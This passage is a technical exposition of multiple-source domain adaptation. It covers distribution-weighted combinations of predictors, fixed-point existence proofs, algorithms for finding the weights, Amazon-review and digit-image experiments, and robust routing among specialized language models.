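In the two-point example, a never occurs in the second domain, so the first predictor gets all the weight on a and the output is 1. On b, the second predictor gets all the weight and the output is 0. The combination has zero loss on every mixture if both weights in z are positive.

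That example is unusually easy because each input occurs in only one domain. In a harder version, the domains overlap, so that a makes up 90% of the first domain and 10% of the second, and b makes up the rest of each. The correct outputs and the two constant predictors stay the same. Each predictor now has a risk of 0.1 on its own domain, and a fixed-weight average still has a risk of 1/2 on the equal mixture. The distribution-weighted combination with z = (0.5, 0.5) gives the first predictor a weight of 0.9 on a and 0.1 on b, so the combination outputs those same values. Its loss is 0.1 on both inputs, so its risk is 0.1 on every mixture of the two domains.

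The choice of z matters once the domains overlap. With z = (0.8, 0.2), the combination outputs about 0.97 on a and 0.31 on b. Its risk is 0.055 on the first domain and 0.28 on the second, which averages to exactly 0.1 on the mixture with weights 0.8 and 0.2. On a target consisting entirely of the second domain, its risk would be nearly three times as high.

In their paper on the Rényi divergence, Mansour and colleagues used a more geometric example. Four clusters of points lie in the plane, centred on (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and the correct label is the sign of the product of the two coordinates. Both training domains contain the first and third clusters, but only one contains the second and only the other contains the fourth. A straight line can separate the labels reasonably well within either domain, but it misclassifies the cluster missing from that domain. The combination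 mostly avoids this error because a point in the second or fourth cluster is more probable in the domain that contains that cluster, so that domain's predictor gets most of the weight.

### When the mixture is known

If the learner knows the target's weights λ, using them as z is enough. The resulting risk on the target is at most ε:

$$\begin{aligned}
R_{D_\lambda}(h_\lambda)&=\sum_x D_\lambda(x)\,L\Big(\sum_i\frac{\lambda_iD_i(x)}{D_\lambda(x)}h_i(x),\,f(x)\Big)\\
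&\le\sum_x D_\lambda(x)\sum_i\frac{\lambda_iD_i(x)}{D_\lambda(x)}\,L(h_i(x),f(x))\\
&=\sum_i\lambda_i\sum_xD_i(x)\,L(h_i(x),f(x))=\sum_i\lambda_iR_{D_i}(h_i)\le\varepsilon.
\end{aligned}$$

The inequality in the second line follows from convexity. Then D_λ(x) cancels, leaving each predictor's risk on its own domain. The calculation therefore doesn't need the risks of h_i on the other domains, which are unknown. With fixed weights, D_λ(x) would not cancel, and each predictor's loss would be averaged over the whole target distribution.

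The convexity assumption rules out the 0–1 loss, since a weighted average of 0/1 predictions is usually neither 0 nor 1. One way around this is to pick a single predictor at random for each input, using the same weights as probabilities, which gives an expected error rate of at most ε. Another is to round the combined output to 0 or 1. The rounded answer is wrong only when the absolute loss is at least 1/2, so the error rate is at most 2ε.

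### Equal weights

A learner who knows nothing about the mixture might set every z_i to 1/k. By the result just proved, this combination has risk at most ε on the equal mixture of the training domains. Each domain makes up 1/k of that mixture, so the risk is at most kε on each domain, and hence on every mixture.

In their later paper, Mansour and colleagues proved the same limit for a family of related rules. One rule uses the predictor whose domain gives the input the highest probability. This rule is attractive because it doesn't average the predictors, so its proof doesn't need convexity.

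The factor k is a real cost. For k = 2, the 2008 paper states that the absolute loss can be as high as 2ε − ε². The following domains produce that value for ε = 0.1:

| Input | Share of domain 1 | Share of domain 2 | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 90% | 10% | right | wrong |
| b | 10% | 0% | wrong | – |
| c | 0% | 90% | – | right |

Each predictor has a risk of 10% on its own domain. On b, the combination uses only predictor 1 and is always wrong. On a, predictor 2 gets a weight of 0.1, which adds a loss of 0.1 on 90% of domain 1. The combination's risk is therefore 10% + 9% = 19% on domain 1 and 1% on domain 2.

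With more domains, such small contributions add up. Suppose the first of ten domains contains only the input a, and its predictor is always right. In each of the other nine, a makes up 1% of the inputs, and the predictor is wrong on a and right on everything else. The equal-weights combination then has a risk of 0.09/1.09 ≈ 8.3% on the first domain, although no predictor has a risk above 1% on its own domain. With k domains and ε in place of 1%, the risk is (k − 1)ε/(1 + (k − 1)ε), which grows almost in proportion to k as long as kε is small.

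Better weights remove the problem. In the table's example, z = (0.99, 0.01) lowers the risk on domain 1 from 19% to 10.1% and the risk on domain 2 to about 0.01%.

### One set of weights for every mixture

The main theorem of the 2008 paper is that such weights always exist. For any labelling function f and any δ > 0, if each predictor has risk at most ε on its own domain, then some distribution-weighted combination, slightly modified as explained below, has risk at most ε + δ on every mixture. This bound doesn't depend on the number of domains. With fifty domains and ε = 1%, equal weights guarantee a risk of at most 50%, and the best weights lower that limit to almost exactly 1%.

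Mansour and colleagues first proved a weaker version by treating the problem as a game. An opponent picks a training domain, and the learner picks weights z to minimize the risk of h_z on that domain. If the opponent picks domains at random with probabilities μ, the learner can choose z = μ and keep the average risk at or below ε, by the known-mixture result. The minimax theorem then implies that the learner can choose first, without seeing the opponent's choice, and still keep the risk to at most about ε. But the learner may have to randomize among several sets of weights. Because the loss is convex, averaging the outputs of the corresponding combinations works at least as well as randomizing.

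This gives a predictor with risk at most ε + δ on every mixture. However, it averages several distribution-weighted combinations, each with its own z, and usually no single z reproduces that average. In the overlapping example with two inputs, the odds in favour of the first predictor are 81 times as high on a as on b for every z, but an average of two different combinations generally has a different ratio. The minimax argument therefore doesn't give a single set of weights.

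To get one, Mansour and colleagues used *Brouwer's fixed-point theorem*. It states that if a continuous function maps a closed, bounded, convex set into itself, then it leaves at least one point of the set where it is. The possible weights z form such a set. The function they chose raises the weights of domains where the current combination has a high risk:

$$\phi_i(z)=\frac{z_iR_{D_i}(h_z)+\eta'/k}{\gamma(z)+\eta'},\qquad \gamma(z)=\sum_jz_jR_{D_j}(h_z).$$

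Each weight is multiplied by the risk on its domain, and the denominator rescales the results to add up to 1. The small constant η′ > 0 keeps the denominator and all the new weights positive. At a fixed point, φ_i(z) = z_i for every i. Multiplying by the denominator and dividing by z_i gives

$$R_{D_i}(h_z)=\gamma+\eta'-\frac{\eta'}{kz_i}\le\gamma+\eta'.$$

So no domain has a risk more than η′ above the weighted average γ. Mansour and colleagues describe the risks at this point as nearly equal, but a domain whose weight is about as small as η′ can have a risk far below the others. This happens in the table's example, where almost all the weight has to go to domain 1. The theorem still holds, because it requires only an upper limit on each domain's risk.

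So far the argument would work equally well for fixed-weight averages. In the two-point counterexample, the weights (0.5, 0.5) equalize the risks at 1/2 each. The distribution-weighted combination differs in that its γ is small. By the averaging identity, γ is the risk of h_z on the mixture D_z, whose weights are the same z that the combination uses. The known-mixture result bounds this risk by ε. The risk on each training domain is therefore at most ε + η′, and so is the risk on every mixture.

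The remaining gap is that Brouwer's theorem requires a continuous function, and h_z can jump. In the table's example, c occurs only in domain 2. For any positive z_2, however small, the output on c is that of predictor 2. At z_2 = 0 the formula becomes 0/0. Since c makes up 90% of domain 2, the risk there can change abruptly at that point. To prevent this, Mansour and colleagues mixed in a little of the uniform distribution U over all inputs:

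$$h_z^\eta(x)=\sum_{i=1}^k\frac{z_iD_i(x)+\eta\,U(x)/k}{\sum_jz_jD_j(x)+\eta\,U(x)}\,h_i(x).$$

Now the denominator is positive for every x and z, and the risks are continuous in z. On inputs improbable under D_z, the combination moves towards a plain average of the predictors. Repeating the known-mixture calculation with the additional term gives γ ≤ ε + ηM, because the uniform distribution has total probability 1 and the loss never exceeds M. The final bound is ε + ηM + η′, which equals ε + δ when η = δ/(2M) and η′ = δ/2.

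Worst-case training can't get below OPT, the lowest worst-domain risk of any predictor in its class. OPT may be high even if the class contains a good predictor for each domain. The distribution-weighted combination usually lies outside the class, so this limit doesn't apply to it. Under shared labelling, if each domain has a good predictor, there is always a single predictor that is good on all of them.

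The proof doesn't show how to find the weights. *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems* (2017) describes finding them as a difficult question that the original work left open, because it required solving a Brouwer fixed-point problem. Later work introduced algorithms for finding the weights.

Generative models need a somewhat different result because the combined model must itself be a probability distribution over texts. Cortes and colleagues proved that a robust set of input-dependent weights exists here too, using Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to functions whose values are sets. The guarantee is necessarily weaker in some cases. They show that if k perfect models cover domains that don't overlap, any fixed-weight average has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at least ln k from some domain. Input-dependent weights can't avoid this when the target is a single domain,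 because the combined model's total probability of 1 is divided among k domains, so at least one gets 1/k or less. This limit doesn't apply to a predictor of labels, because it receives the input instead of generating it.

### When the labels are unknown

The main theorem states that for each labelling function f, there are weights that work for every mixture. The weights may depend on f because the function φ contains the risks on the training domains. Computing those risks requires the correct outputs, but the learner in this problem has no labelled data.

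If predictor 1 were right on b in the table's example, equal weights would give a risk of 9% on domain 1 instead of 19%. The learner has only the two input distributions, the two predictors and the knowledge that each predictor has a risk of at most 10%. This information is compatible with both cases, so the learner can't tell whether equal weights meet the 10% target.

Mansour and colleagues dealt with this by considering all *consistent* labelling functions, meaning those under which every h_i has a risk of at most ε on its own domain. The true f is one of them. For losses that satisfy the triangle inequality, L(u, w) ≤ L(u, v) + L(v, w), they proved that a single set of weights gives a risk of at most 3ε + δ on every mixture and for every consistent labelling function.

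The proof starts by choosing any consistent function g and taking the weights that the main theorem provides for it. The resulting combination h has a risk of at most ε + δ when g supplies the correct outputs. If the truth is f instead, the triangle inequality adds at most the expected loss between f and g on the target. To limit that, compare both functions with h_λ, the combination that uses the target's own weights. The known-mixture result holds for every consistent labelling function, because its weights don't depend on the labels. So h_λ is within ε of f and within ε of g, and f and g are within 2ε of each other:

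$$R^f_{D_\lambda}(h)\le \underbrace{R^g_{D_\lambda}(h)}_{\le\,\varepsilon+\delta}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_{x\sim D_\lambda}L(g(x),f(x))}_{\le\,2\varepsilon}\le 3\varepsilon+\delta.$$

The superscript indicates which function supplies the correct outputs. The learner does not need to know λ or compute h_λ, which appears only in the proof. It also does not need labels, because consistency depends only on the input distributions, the predictors and ε. In principle, one could search for a consistent g and then compute weights for it, but the search could require a lot of computation.

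The 3ε result is useful only with four or more domains. Equal weights need no search, and their kε bound also holds for every consistent labelling function. That bound is 2ε with two domains and essentially the same as the 3ε result with three. Mansour and colleagues wrote that they were unable to prove a bound close to ε for all consistent functions at once, and they didn't show that 3ε is the best possible.

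The absolute loss satisfies the triangle inequality, while the squared loss satisfies only a weaker version with an additional factor of 2. For the squared loss, the same argument therefore gives about 10ε.

### Amazon reviews

Mansour and colleagues tested the combination on Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods, with 2,000 reviews in each category. The task was to predict the star rating, from 1 to 5, with squared error as the loss. They trained one predictor per category by support vector regression, and its inputs were which of about 4,000 common words occurred in a review. For the input distributions, they used simple language models that assign a probability to a review from the frequencies of its words.

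In one experiment, the test set contained 150 reviews from each category, and the remaining 1,850 per category were used for training. Over 20 random splits, the individual predictors did poorly on this mixture, and the distribution-weighted combination beat the fixed-weight average. The combination's error was no higher than the highest error any of the four predictors had on its own category, as the theory predicts. Further tests used mixtures of book and kitchen reviews, and of DVD and electronics reviews, in varying proportions. The distribution-weighted combination again did better than the fixed-weight average and the individual predictors.

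These experiments tested only the known-mixture result. In each of them, Mansour and colleagues set z equal to the true proportions of the test set, which a learner facing an unknown mixture wouldn't have. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* left this version out of its comparisons because it was "not a real solution". That paper repeated the study on the same four categories with a vocabulary of 2,500 words and with weights that an algorithm had found without any target data. The mean squared errors, averaged over ten repetitions, were:

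| Predictor | Books | DVDs | Electronics | Kitchen | All four equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on books | 1.73 | 2.01 | 2.24 | 2.18 | 2.04 |
| Trained on DVDs | 2.12 | 1.78 | 2.10 | 2.12 | 2.03 |
| Trained on electronics | 2.40 | 2.31 | 1.50 | 1.69 | 1.98 |
| Trained on kitchen goods | 2.29 | 2.20 | 1.69 | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| Average with equal fixed weights | 1.86 | 1.84 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.74 |
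| Distribution-weighted combination | 1.72 | 1.78 | 1.49 | 1.45 | 1.61 |

The highest risk of any predictor on its own category is 1.78, so ε is 1.78 here. The combination's highest risk is also 1.78, on DVDs, so it is within the bound on every mixture of the four categories. A competing method that retrains for each target, using the target's unlabelled reviews, had an error of 1.82 on the equal mixture.

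The combination's advantage over the fixed-weight average is much smaller here than in the two-point example. On the equal mixture, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 1.27 stars for the combination and 1.32 for the average. The advantage is presumably smaller because these predictors have a lot in common. A word like "terrible" lowers the rating in all four categories, whereas the two predictors in the counterexample disagree on every input.

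On each of the four categories, the combination's risk is almost identical to that of the predictor trained on that category. The risks therefore differ across categories, although the fixed-point argument might lead one to expect them to be equal. This would happen if the language models nearly always identified a review's category correctly. The combination would then use the matching predictor almost regardless of z, and no choice of z could reduce the risk on DVDs to the level of kitchen goods. Good values of z would be easy to find, and most of the difficulty would lie in estimating the input distributions well enough to recognize the category.

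## Finding the weights when densities and labels are uncertain

The 2008 theorem gives no way to compute the weights z, and it assumes exact input distributions and one shared labelling function. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang's *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* gives an algorithm for finding the weights, allows domains to label the same input differently, and works out how much the guarantee weakens when the distributions are estimated.

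### When domains disagree about labels

Their theory covers two kinds of predictor. A regression predictor outputs a number h_i(x), and the combination weights it by D_i(x), as before. A probability predictor outputs h_i(x, y), its probability that x has label y, and the combination weights it by the probability of the whole pair:

$$h_z(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^k\frac{z_iD_i(x,y)}{\sum_jz_jD_j(x,y)}\,h_i(x,y).$$

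Both forms also contain the small uniform term with η, left out here.

For regression, suppose the target's inputs are a mixture of the training inputs, and all possible targets label inputs in the same way. The bound on the target's risk then rises from ε + δ to ε_T + δ, where

$$\varepsilon_T=\max_i\Big[\mathbb E_{x\sim D_i}\,d_\alpha\big(D_T(\cdot|x)\,\|\,D_i(\cdot|x)\big)^{\alpha-1}\Big]^{\frac1\alpha}\varepsilon^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}}M^{\frac1\alpha}.$$

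D_T(·|x) is the target's label probabilities at x, and α can be any number above 1. If the label probabilities agree everywhere, d_α is 1, and the bound approaches ε as α grows. Suppose instead that every review has an 80% chance of being favourable in the training domains and a 70% chance in the target. As α grows, the factor in front of ε approaches the largest ratio between the label probabilities, 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. A predictor that always answers "favourable" has an absolute loss of 0.2 in training and 0.3 on the target, so the bound is exact here.

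The bound becomes uninformative when labels are certain but conflict between domains. If "I was asleep within ten minutes" is always favourable in one training domain and never in the target, the ratio is infinite and so is ε_T, even if the sentence is so rare that it barely affects the actual risk.

The probability form's bound avoids the problem, since it is ε + δ on every mixture whether or not the domains share a labelling, but the combined scores may not help to choose a label. For example, suppose two domains contain the same single input, with label 1 in the first and label 0 in the second, and each predictor is perfect on its own domain. Only the first domain gives any probability to the input with label 1, so the combination's score for that label is the first predictor's, which is 1. Likewise, the score for label 0 is 1. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the score of the actual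 label, so it is zero in both domains. But the two scores add up to 2 and, because they are equal, give no reason to prefer either label.

Dividing the scores by their sum turns them into probabilities. In the example, both become 1/2, and the loss is ln 2 in each domain. With k domains and k conflicting labels, the loss is ln k. No other rule can guarantee a lower loss, because at least one of the k labels must get a probability of 1/k or lower.

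The rescaled form does work under shared labelling. The label probabilities cancel from the weights, so the scores would add up to 1 without the uniform term. That term adds at most η|Y|/μ, where |Y| is the number of possible labels. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang proved a bound of ε + δ for this form, provided that every domain gives every pair (x, y) at least μ times its probability under the uniform distribution. This condition is strong because it excludes any input whose label is certain and any domains that don't overlap. For domains that disagree about labels, they recommend weighting probability predictors by D_i(x) alone. The outputs then add up to 1 without rescaling, and the regression bound applies. They also used this form in their image experiments.

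### The search as a difference of convex functions

The existence proof needs weights for which the risk on each training domain is barely above the risk on the mixture D_z. So the natural thing is to minimize the largest excess:

$$\min_z\max_i\,\big[R_{D_i}(h_z)-R_{D_z}(h_z)\big].$$

R_{D_z} is a weighted average of the risks on the training domains, so the largest excess is never negative. The existence theorem implies that the largest excess can be made arbitrarily close to zero. In the earlier example with two overlapping inputs, it was 0.18 with weights (0.8, 0.2) and zero with equal weights.

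The excess is not a convex function of z, because z appears in both the numerator and the denominator of h_z. A general-purpose optimizer could therefore get stuck in a local minimum. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang showed that for the squared loss and the cross-entropy loss, each excess can be written as u_i(z) − v_i(z), where u_i and v_i are both convex. For the squared loss, the main step is to add −2M log K_z(x) to the loss at x, where K_z is the denominator of h_z. The sum is convex because the loss is at most M. The added term is also convex, so the loss equals the sum minus this term, which is a difference of two convex functions. For the cross-entropy loss, the decomposition follows from writing the logarithm of a fraction as a difference of logarithms.

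*Difference-of-convex programming* then improves the weights step by step:

1. Start from any weights z_0.
2. At the current weights z_t, replace each v_i by its tangent plane. A convex function never lies below its tangent plane, so u_i minus the plane is at least as large as the true excess, and equal to it at z_t.
3. Minimize the largest of these new functions, which is a convex problem, and take the solution as z_{t+1}.

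The largest excess can't increase from one step to the next, and the procedure converges to a stationary point, where no small change in the weights brings a first-order improvement. The paper does not prove that this point is the global optimum, but the optimal value is known to be essentially zero, so the final value shows how close the search came to it. If the search stops with a largest excess of γ above zero, the existence argument still gives a risk of at most ε + ηM + γ on every mixture.

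This was tested on two artificial problems with known true distributions. One was a regression problem with two domains built from four overlapping clusters, and the other had three domains and three classes. In both, the largest excess approached zero from every starting point tested.

### Where the labels come from

Computing the excess requires the risk on each training domain, and therefore labels. For images of digits, Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang used 200 labelled examples per domain. This is a modest requirement, but the learner in the 2008 problem had no labels. A simpler check with labelled examples is to measure the finished combination's risk on each training domain. The highest of these risks is an upper bound on the risk on every mixture.

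For the Amazon reviews, *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* searched for the weights without using true labels. The procedure, described in an appendix, draws 10,000 artificial texts from each category's language model and labels each text with the average output of the predictors whose categories produced it. Two categories would rarely produce the same text, so most labels were probably one predictor's output. The search therefore finds weights that suit one labelling function consistent with the predictors, which may not be the true one. Only the weaker guarantee for unknown labelling functions applies to weights found this way.

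Setting z to the target's true proportions gave almost the same error as using the weights from the search. This supports the earlier suspicion that z hardly matters for these reviews.

### Digits and office objects

The image experiments are a harder test, because some of the single-domain networks fail badly elsewhere. The digits came from SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers) and from MNIST and USPS (grey images of handwriting). A network trained on MNIST classified 99.2% of MNIST test images correctly but only 15.7% of SVHN images. The Office dataset contains 4,110 pictures of 31 kinds of object, taken from Amazon's website, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. The accuracies in per cent were:

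| Test data | Network trained on that domain | Average with equal fixed weights | Distribution-weighted combination | One network trained on all domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 92.3 | 75.7 | 91.4 | 90.9 |
| MNIST | 99.2 | 91.3 | 98.8 | 99.1 |
| USPS | 96.6 | 92.2 | 95.6 | 96.0 |
| All digits | – | 80.7 | 93.6 | 93.3 |
| Amazon | 75.7 | 69.7 | 75.2 | 72.1 |
| Webcam | 91.1 | 93.1 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
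| SLR camera | 90.9 | 93.2 | 94.0 | 93.7 |
| All Office pictures | – | 75.9 | 80.2 | 79.3 |

On the digit datasets, the combination stayed within one point of each specialized network, while the equal average lost more than 16 points on SVHN. The combination also did about as well as a network trained on all the data, without pooling the data or retraining a network. The search for z took seconds on one processor.

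On the webcam and SLR pictures, the combination beat the specialized networks, but most of that gain did not come from the weights. The equal average also beat them, probably because the two domains are so similar that averaging their networks reduces errors.

A NeurIPS reviewer objected that the submission's experiments did not compare the combination with related methods for learning from several training domains. The tables in the published NeurIPS paper still compare it mainly with single-domain predictors, fixed averages and joint training. They show that distribution weights are much better than fixed weights, but not that this is the best available method.

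### The price of estimated densities

In all the experiments on real data, the learner had to estimate the input distributions. Let D̂_i be the estimate of D_i, and let ĥ be the combination built from the estimates. For some weights, and for every α > 1,

$$R_T(\hat h)\le\big[(\hat\varepsilon+\delta)\,d_\alpha(T\,\|\,\hat{\mathcal D})\big]^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}}M^{\frac1\alpha},\qquad \hat\varepsilon=\max_i\big[\varepsilon\,d_\alpha(\hat D_i\,\|\,D_i)\big]^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}}M^{\frac1\alpha}.$$

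Here d_α(T‖𝒟̂) is the divergence of the target from the closest mixture of the *estimated* domains. Estimation errors therefore affect the bound in two ways. They raise the limit on each predictor's risk from ε to ε̂, because the predictor's guarantee holds on D_i, not D̂_i. They also separate the target from the estimated mixtures, even if the target is a perfect mixture of the true domains.

When every estimate is within a factor c of the true probability at every input, we can let α go to infinity, and the bound becomes c²ε. A factor of 1.2 makes the bound 44% larger than ε, and a factor of 10 turns a risk of 1% into a bound of 100%. Accuracy on average is not enough, because the bound is only useful for large α, where d_α depends heavily on the inputs with the worst errors. With α = 2, M = 1, ε = 1% and both divergences equal to 1.2, the bound is 36%, and even perfect estimates would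 give 32% at that α.

Few estimates for text or images are that accurate. A bigram language model, the kind used for the Amazon reviews, multiplies together the probability of each word given the one before. If each of these probabilities is 5% too high, the estimate for a 100-word review is too high by a factor of 1.05¹⁰⁰, about 130. For the images, Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang applied kernel density estimation to features from a neural network instead of raw pixels. This method places a small bell curve around each training example and adds the curves up. For smooth densities in d dimensions, its typical error shrinks like n^(−2/(4+d)) with n examples. Halving the error takes 8 times as much data in 2 dimensions and 4,096 times as much in 20, and neural network features usually have many more than 20 dimensions. A later journal version, *Multiple-source adaptation theory and algorithms*, adds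 an analysis of how fast density estimates converge and how this affects the guarantee.

Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang explain that such crude estimates worked so well because the densities only have to indicate the relative importance of the domains. If every D̂_i is too high by the same factor at some input, that factor cancels from the combination and the prediction doesn't change. The error still loosens the bound, because the bound compares each estimate with its own true distribution.

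### Replacing densities with a domain classifier

If only relative densities matter, one can estimate them directly. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2021), in *A Discriminative Technique for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, replaced the k density estimates with one classifier that predicts which domain an input came from. Suppose we pick a domain uniformly at random and draw x from it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x came from domain i is

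$$Q(i|x)=\frac{D_i(x)}{S(x)},\qquad S(x)=\sum_{j=1}^kD_j(x).$$

Substituting D_i(x) = Q(i|x) S(x) into the distribution-weighted combination puts S(x) in every term of the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels:

$$h_z(x)=\sum_{i=1}^k\frac{z_iQ(i|x)}{\sum_jz_jQ(j|x)}\,h_i(x).$$

With exact probabilities, this is the same predictor as before, so the existence theorem still applies. Training the classifier requires only unlabelled inputs, each marked with its domain. If the domains make up unequal shares of the classifier's training data, one can divide each z_i by its domain's share.

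Classifying images by domain is often far easier than estimating each domain's density. To tell house numbers from MNIST digits, a classifier might only need to use whether an image is in colour or grey. A density estimate also has to capture how often each shape, position and stroke width occurs in each domain, and most of this makes no difference to the weights.

An imperfect classifier Q̂ gives the same predictor as substitute domains with densities proportional to Q̂(i|x) S(x), so the theorem for estimated densities applies. Suppose each Q̂(i|x) is within a factor c of Q(i|x). Each substitute density is then within a factor c² of the true one, where the second factor of c comes from rescaling the total probability to 1. This gives a bound of c⁴ε, plus an arbitrarily small constant. If the classifier's probabilities are all within a factor of 1.05 of the true values, the bound is about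 1.22ε. The bound does not depend on the overall density S(x), so it no longer matters how hard S is to estimate.

*A Discriminative Technique for Multiple-Source Adaptation* gives general guarantees in terms of Rényi divergences and learning bounds for a classifier trained by conditional maximum entropy (multinomial logistic regression). According to the paper, these bounds compare favourably with those for kernel density estimation. This makes sense because the error of logistic regression typically shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as much data in any fixed number of dimensions. However, the fitted model approaches the best logistic model, which may differ from the true Q.

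The classifier's probabilities have to be accurate, and a high rate of correct guesses doesn't ensure that. Suppose an input has a 90% chance of coming from domain 1 and a 10% chance of coming from domain 2, but an overconfident classifier outputs 99.9% and 0.1%. It picks the more likely domain, but its probability for domain 2 is too low by a factor of 100. A classifier also has to divide a probability of 1 among the training domains even when an input resembles none of them. A density estimate could show that such an input is improbable under every training domain.

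In experiments on reviews, digits and census records, the classifier version outperformed the density version and other adaptation methods. The comparison on digits was not entirely even, because the density version's figures came from the 2018 paper, which used 200 labelled examples per domain to find z, whereas the new method had 1,000. Some of the improvement on digits may therefore come from better weights. The classifier version still needs labels to find z.

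### What a few target labels add

The approaches so far protect against all mixtures at once, but a learner that can label a few examples from the target can aim for the actual mixture instead. In *A Theory of Multiple-Source Adaptation with Limited Target Labeled Data*, Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2020) study a learner with large labelled samples from k training domains and m_0 labelled examples from the target. They assume that the target is close to some mixture of the training domains, with unknown weights.

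Their basic algorithm lays a grid over the possible mixture weights, trains the best predictor for each mixture on the grid, and keeps the one with the lowest loss on the target sample. With grid spacing s, the result satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R_T(h)\le\min_{h'\in H}R_T(h')+\mathcal E(\lambda^*)+2sM+2M\sqrt{\frac{k\ln(k/(\delta s))}{m_0}}.$$

The term 𝓔(λ*) is small if the training samples are large and some mixture has nearly the same risk as the target for every predictor in H. The last term is the error added by not knowing the weights. It grows with the number of domains and not with the complexity of H, because the target sample is used only to choose among mixtures. Training on the target sample alone would add an error of order √(d/m_0), where d is the VC dimension. With three training domains, 1,280 target labels and d = 1,000,000, √(k/m_0) is about 0.05 and √(d/m_0)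 is about 28, which is useless as a bound because an error rate cannot exceed 1. With the constants and the logarithm included, the last term is about 0.26 at 95% confidence and a spacing of 0.05, so the guarantee is still loose.

No algorithm can avoid a penalty of order √(k/m_0) in general, even with unlimited training data. The proof uses pairs of domains that give opposite labels to one input. The learner knows every domain perfectly but still needs the target sample to determine which domain in each pair has more weight.

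Mansour and colleagues show that weighting each training domain by its own similarity to the target, instead of using the grid, can give the wrong weights. Suppose the target is an equal mixture of domains 1 and 2, and domain 3, which is not part of the mixture, is as far from the target as each of the other two. A rule based on these separate distances gives all three domains a weight of 1/3, although the right weights are 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

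The grid is practical only for a handful of domains, because four domains and a spacing of 0.1 can require up to 64,000 trained models. A faster version adjusts the predictor and the weights together by gradient steps. For strictly convex losses, its objective has the same solution as a search over all weights, but there is no proof that the gradient steps reach it. On an artificial regression problem with four domains and 50 target examples, the losses (in thousandths) were 5.15 for this version, 13.16 for training on the target alone, and 4.47 for a learner given the mixture. With 400 target examples, the losses were 4.74 for this version and 6.06 for training on the target alone.

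They also tested it on four sets of digits, training on three sets and 1,280 labelled images from the fourth, the target. Each target was a separate dataset rather than a mixture of the other three. On MNIST-M, which places MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds, training on the other three sets gave 67.2% accuracy, training on the target sample alone gave 86.3%, and the gradient version gave 89.5%. On ordinary MNIST, the target labels did not improve accuracy, which was 98.4% with training on the other three sets and 98.0% with the gradient version.

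## Choosing among language models for an unknown mix of tasks

Companies and researchers often fine-tune a language model separately for translation, summarization, customer service and other tasks, producing a pool of specialized models. An application built on the pool will receive some mixture of these tasks. Its developers usually can't know the proportions in advance, and users may change them later, for example by asking for more translations once they notice the translations are good. This is multiple-source adaptation with language models as the predictors. Essays can't be averaged the way numerical predictions such as star ratings can, so a natural approach is to choose one model for each prompt.

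### Routers and regret

A *router* is a program that reads a prompt and decides which model answers it. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Adaptation for Robust Model Routing*, start from k tasks, each of which is a distribution D_i over prompts. For each task they pick an *expert* π_i, such as the model with the highest average score on that task. The router w gives prompt x to expert i with probability w(i|x). Each answer has a score between 0 and 1, for instance the probability that a human prefers it to a reference answer. If V_D(π) is the average score of a model or router π on prompts from D, the router's *regret* is

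$$\mathrm{Reg}_D(w)=\max_{\pi}V_D(\pi)-V_D(w),$$

where the maximum is over all single models in the pool. If the best single model would score 0.80 on the target and the router scores 0.77, the regret is 0.03. The regret can be negative, because a router can use different models for different prompts. Low regret doesn't imply good answers. If every model in the pool scores 0.2, a router that also scores 0.2 has no regret.

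Every expert answers every prompt and receives a score, which becomes training data for the router. With five experts and 2,000 prompts for each of five tasks, this takes 50,000 answers. The router learns directly from the scores, so it needs neither density estimates nor the difference-of-convex search from the previous section. In use, only the chosen expert has to answer each prompt.

### Training against the worst mixture

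The ideal router would minimize the highest regret over all mixtures. But the best single model can differ from one mixture to the next, which makes the regret awkward to optimize. Dann and colleagues therefore compare the router with one of two fixed policies:

- Policy A answers each prompt with the expert that has the highest expected score on that prompt.
- Policy B answers each prompt with the expert for the task that the prompt came from.

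Suppose the summarization expert scores 0.8 on half of the summarization prompts and 0.4 on the rest, while the translation expert scores 0.5 on all of them. Policy A averages 0.65 on this task and policy B averages 0.6. Policy A is the more demanding standard, but noisy scores make it look better than it is. If two experts each independently have an even chance of scoring 0 or 1 on a prompt, each has an expected score of 0.5, but the higher of their two scores averages 0.75. Any router would then appear to lose 0.25 relative to policy A, even though no router could do better.

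Training adjusts the router and the task weights together, much as worst-case training does. Each round

1. draws a prompt from every task, with all the experts' scores;
2. computes, for each task, the gap between the comparison policy's score and the router's expected score;
3. raises the weights of tasks with large gaps, using an exponential rule;
4. updates the router to improve its weighted expected score.

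The final router averages the routers from all T rounds. For neural networks, Dann and colleagues suggest averaging the parameters instead, which their theorem doesn't cover.

The comparison policy affects only the weights in step 3. Its score doesn't depend on the router, so for any given weights the same router is best under either comparison policy.

### What the regret bound requires

For policy B, let n_i be the number of prompts from task i and W the class of possible routers. With probability at least 1 − O(δ), the trained router satisfies, on every mixture,

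$$\mathrm{Reg}_{D_\lambda}(\bar w)\le\sum_i\lambda_i\,\mathrm{Reg}_{D_i}(\pi_i)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i^2C}{n_i}}+\max_i\frac{\lambda_iC}{n_i}\right)+O\!\left(\frac1{\sqrt T}\right),\qquad C=\log\frac{|W|}{\delta}.$$

The first term is zero if each expert is the best model in the pool for its task. The second comes from having a finite sample of prompts and is largest when the target consists entirely of the task with the fewest prompts. The last term comes from stopping after T rounds.

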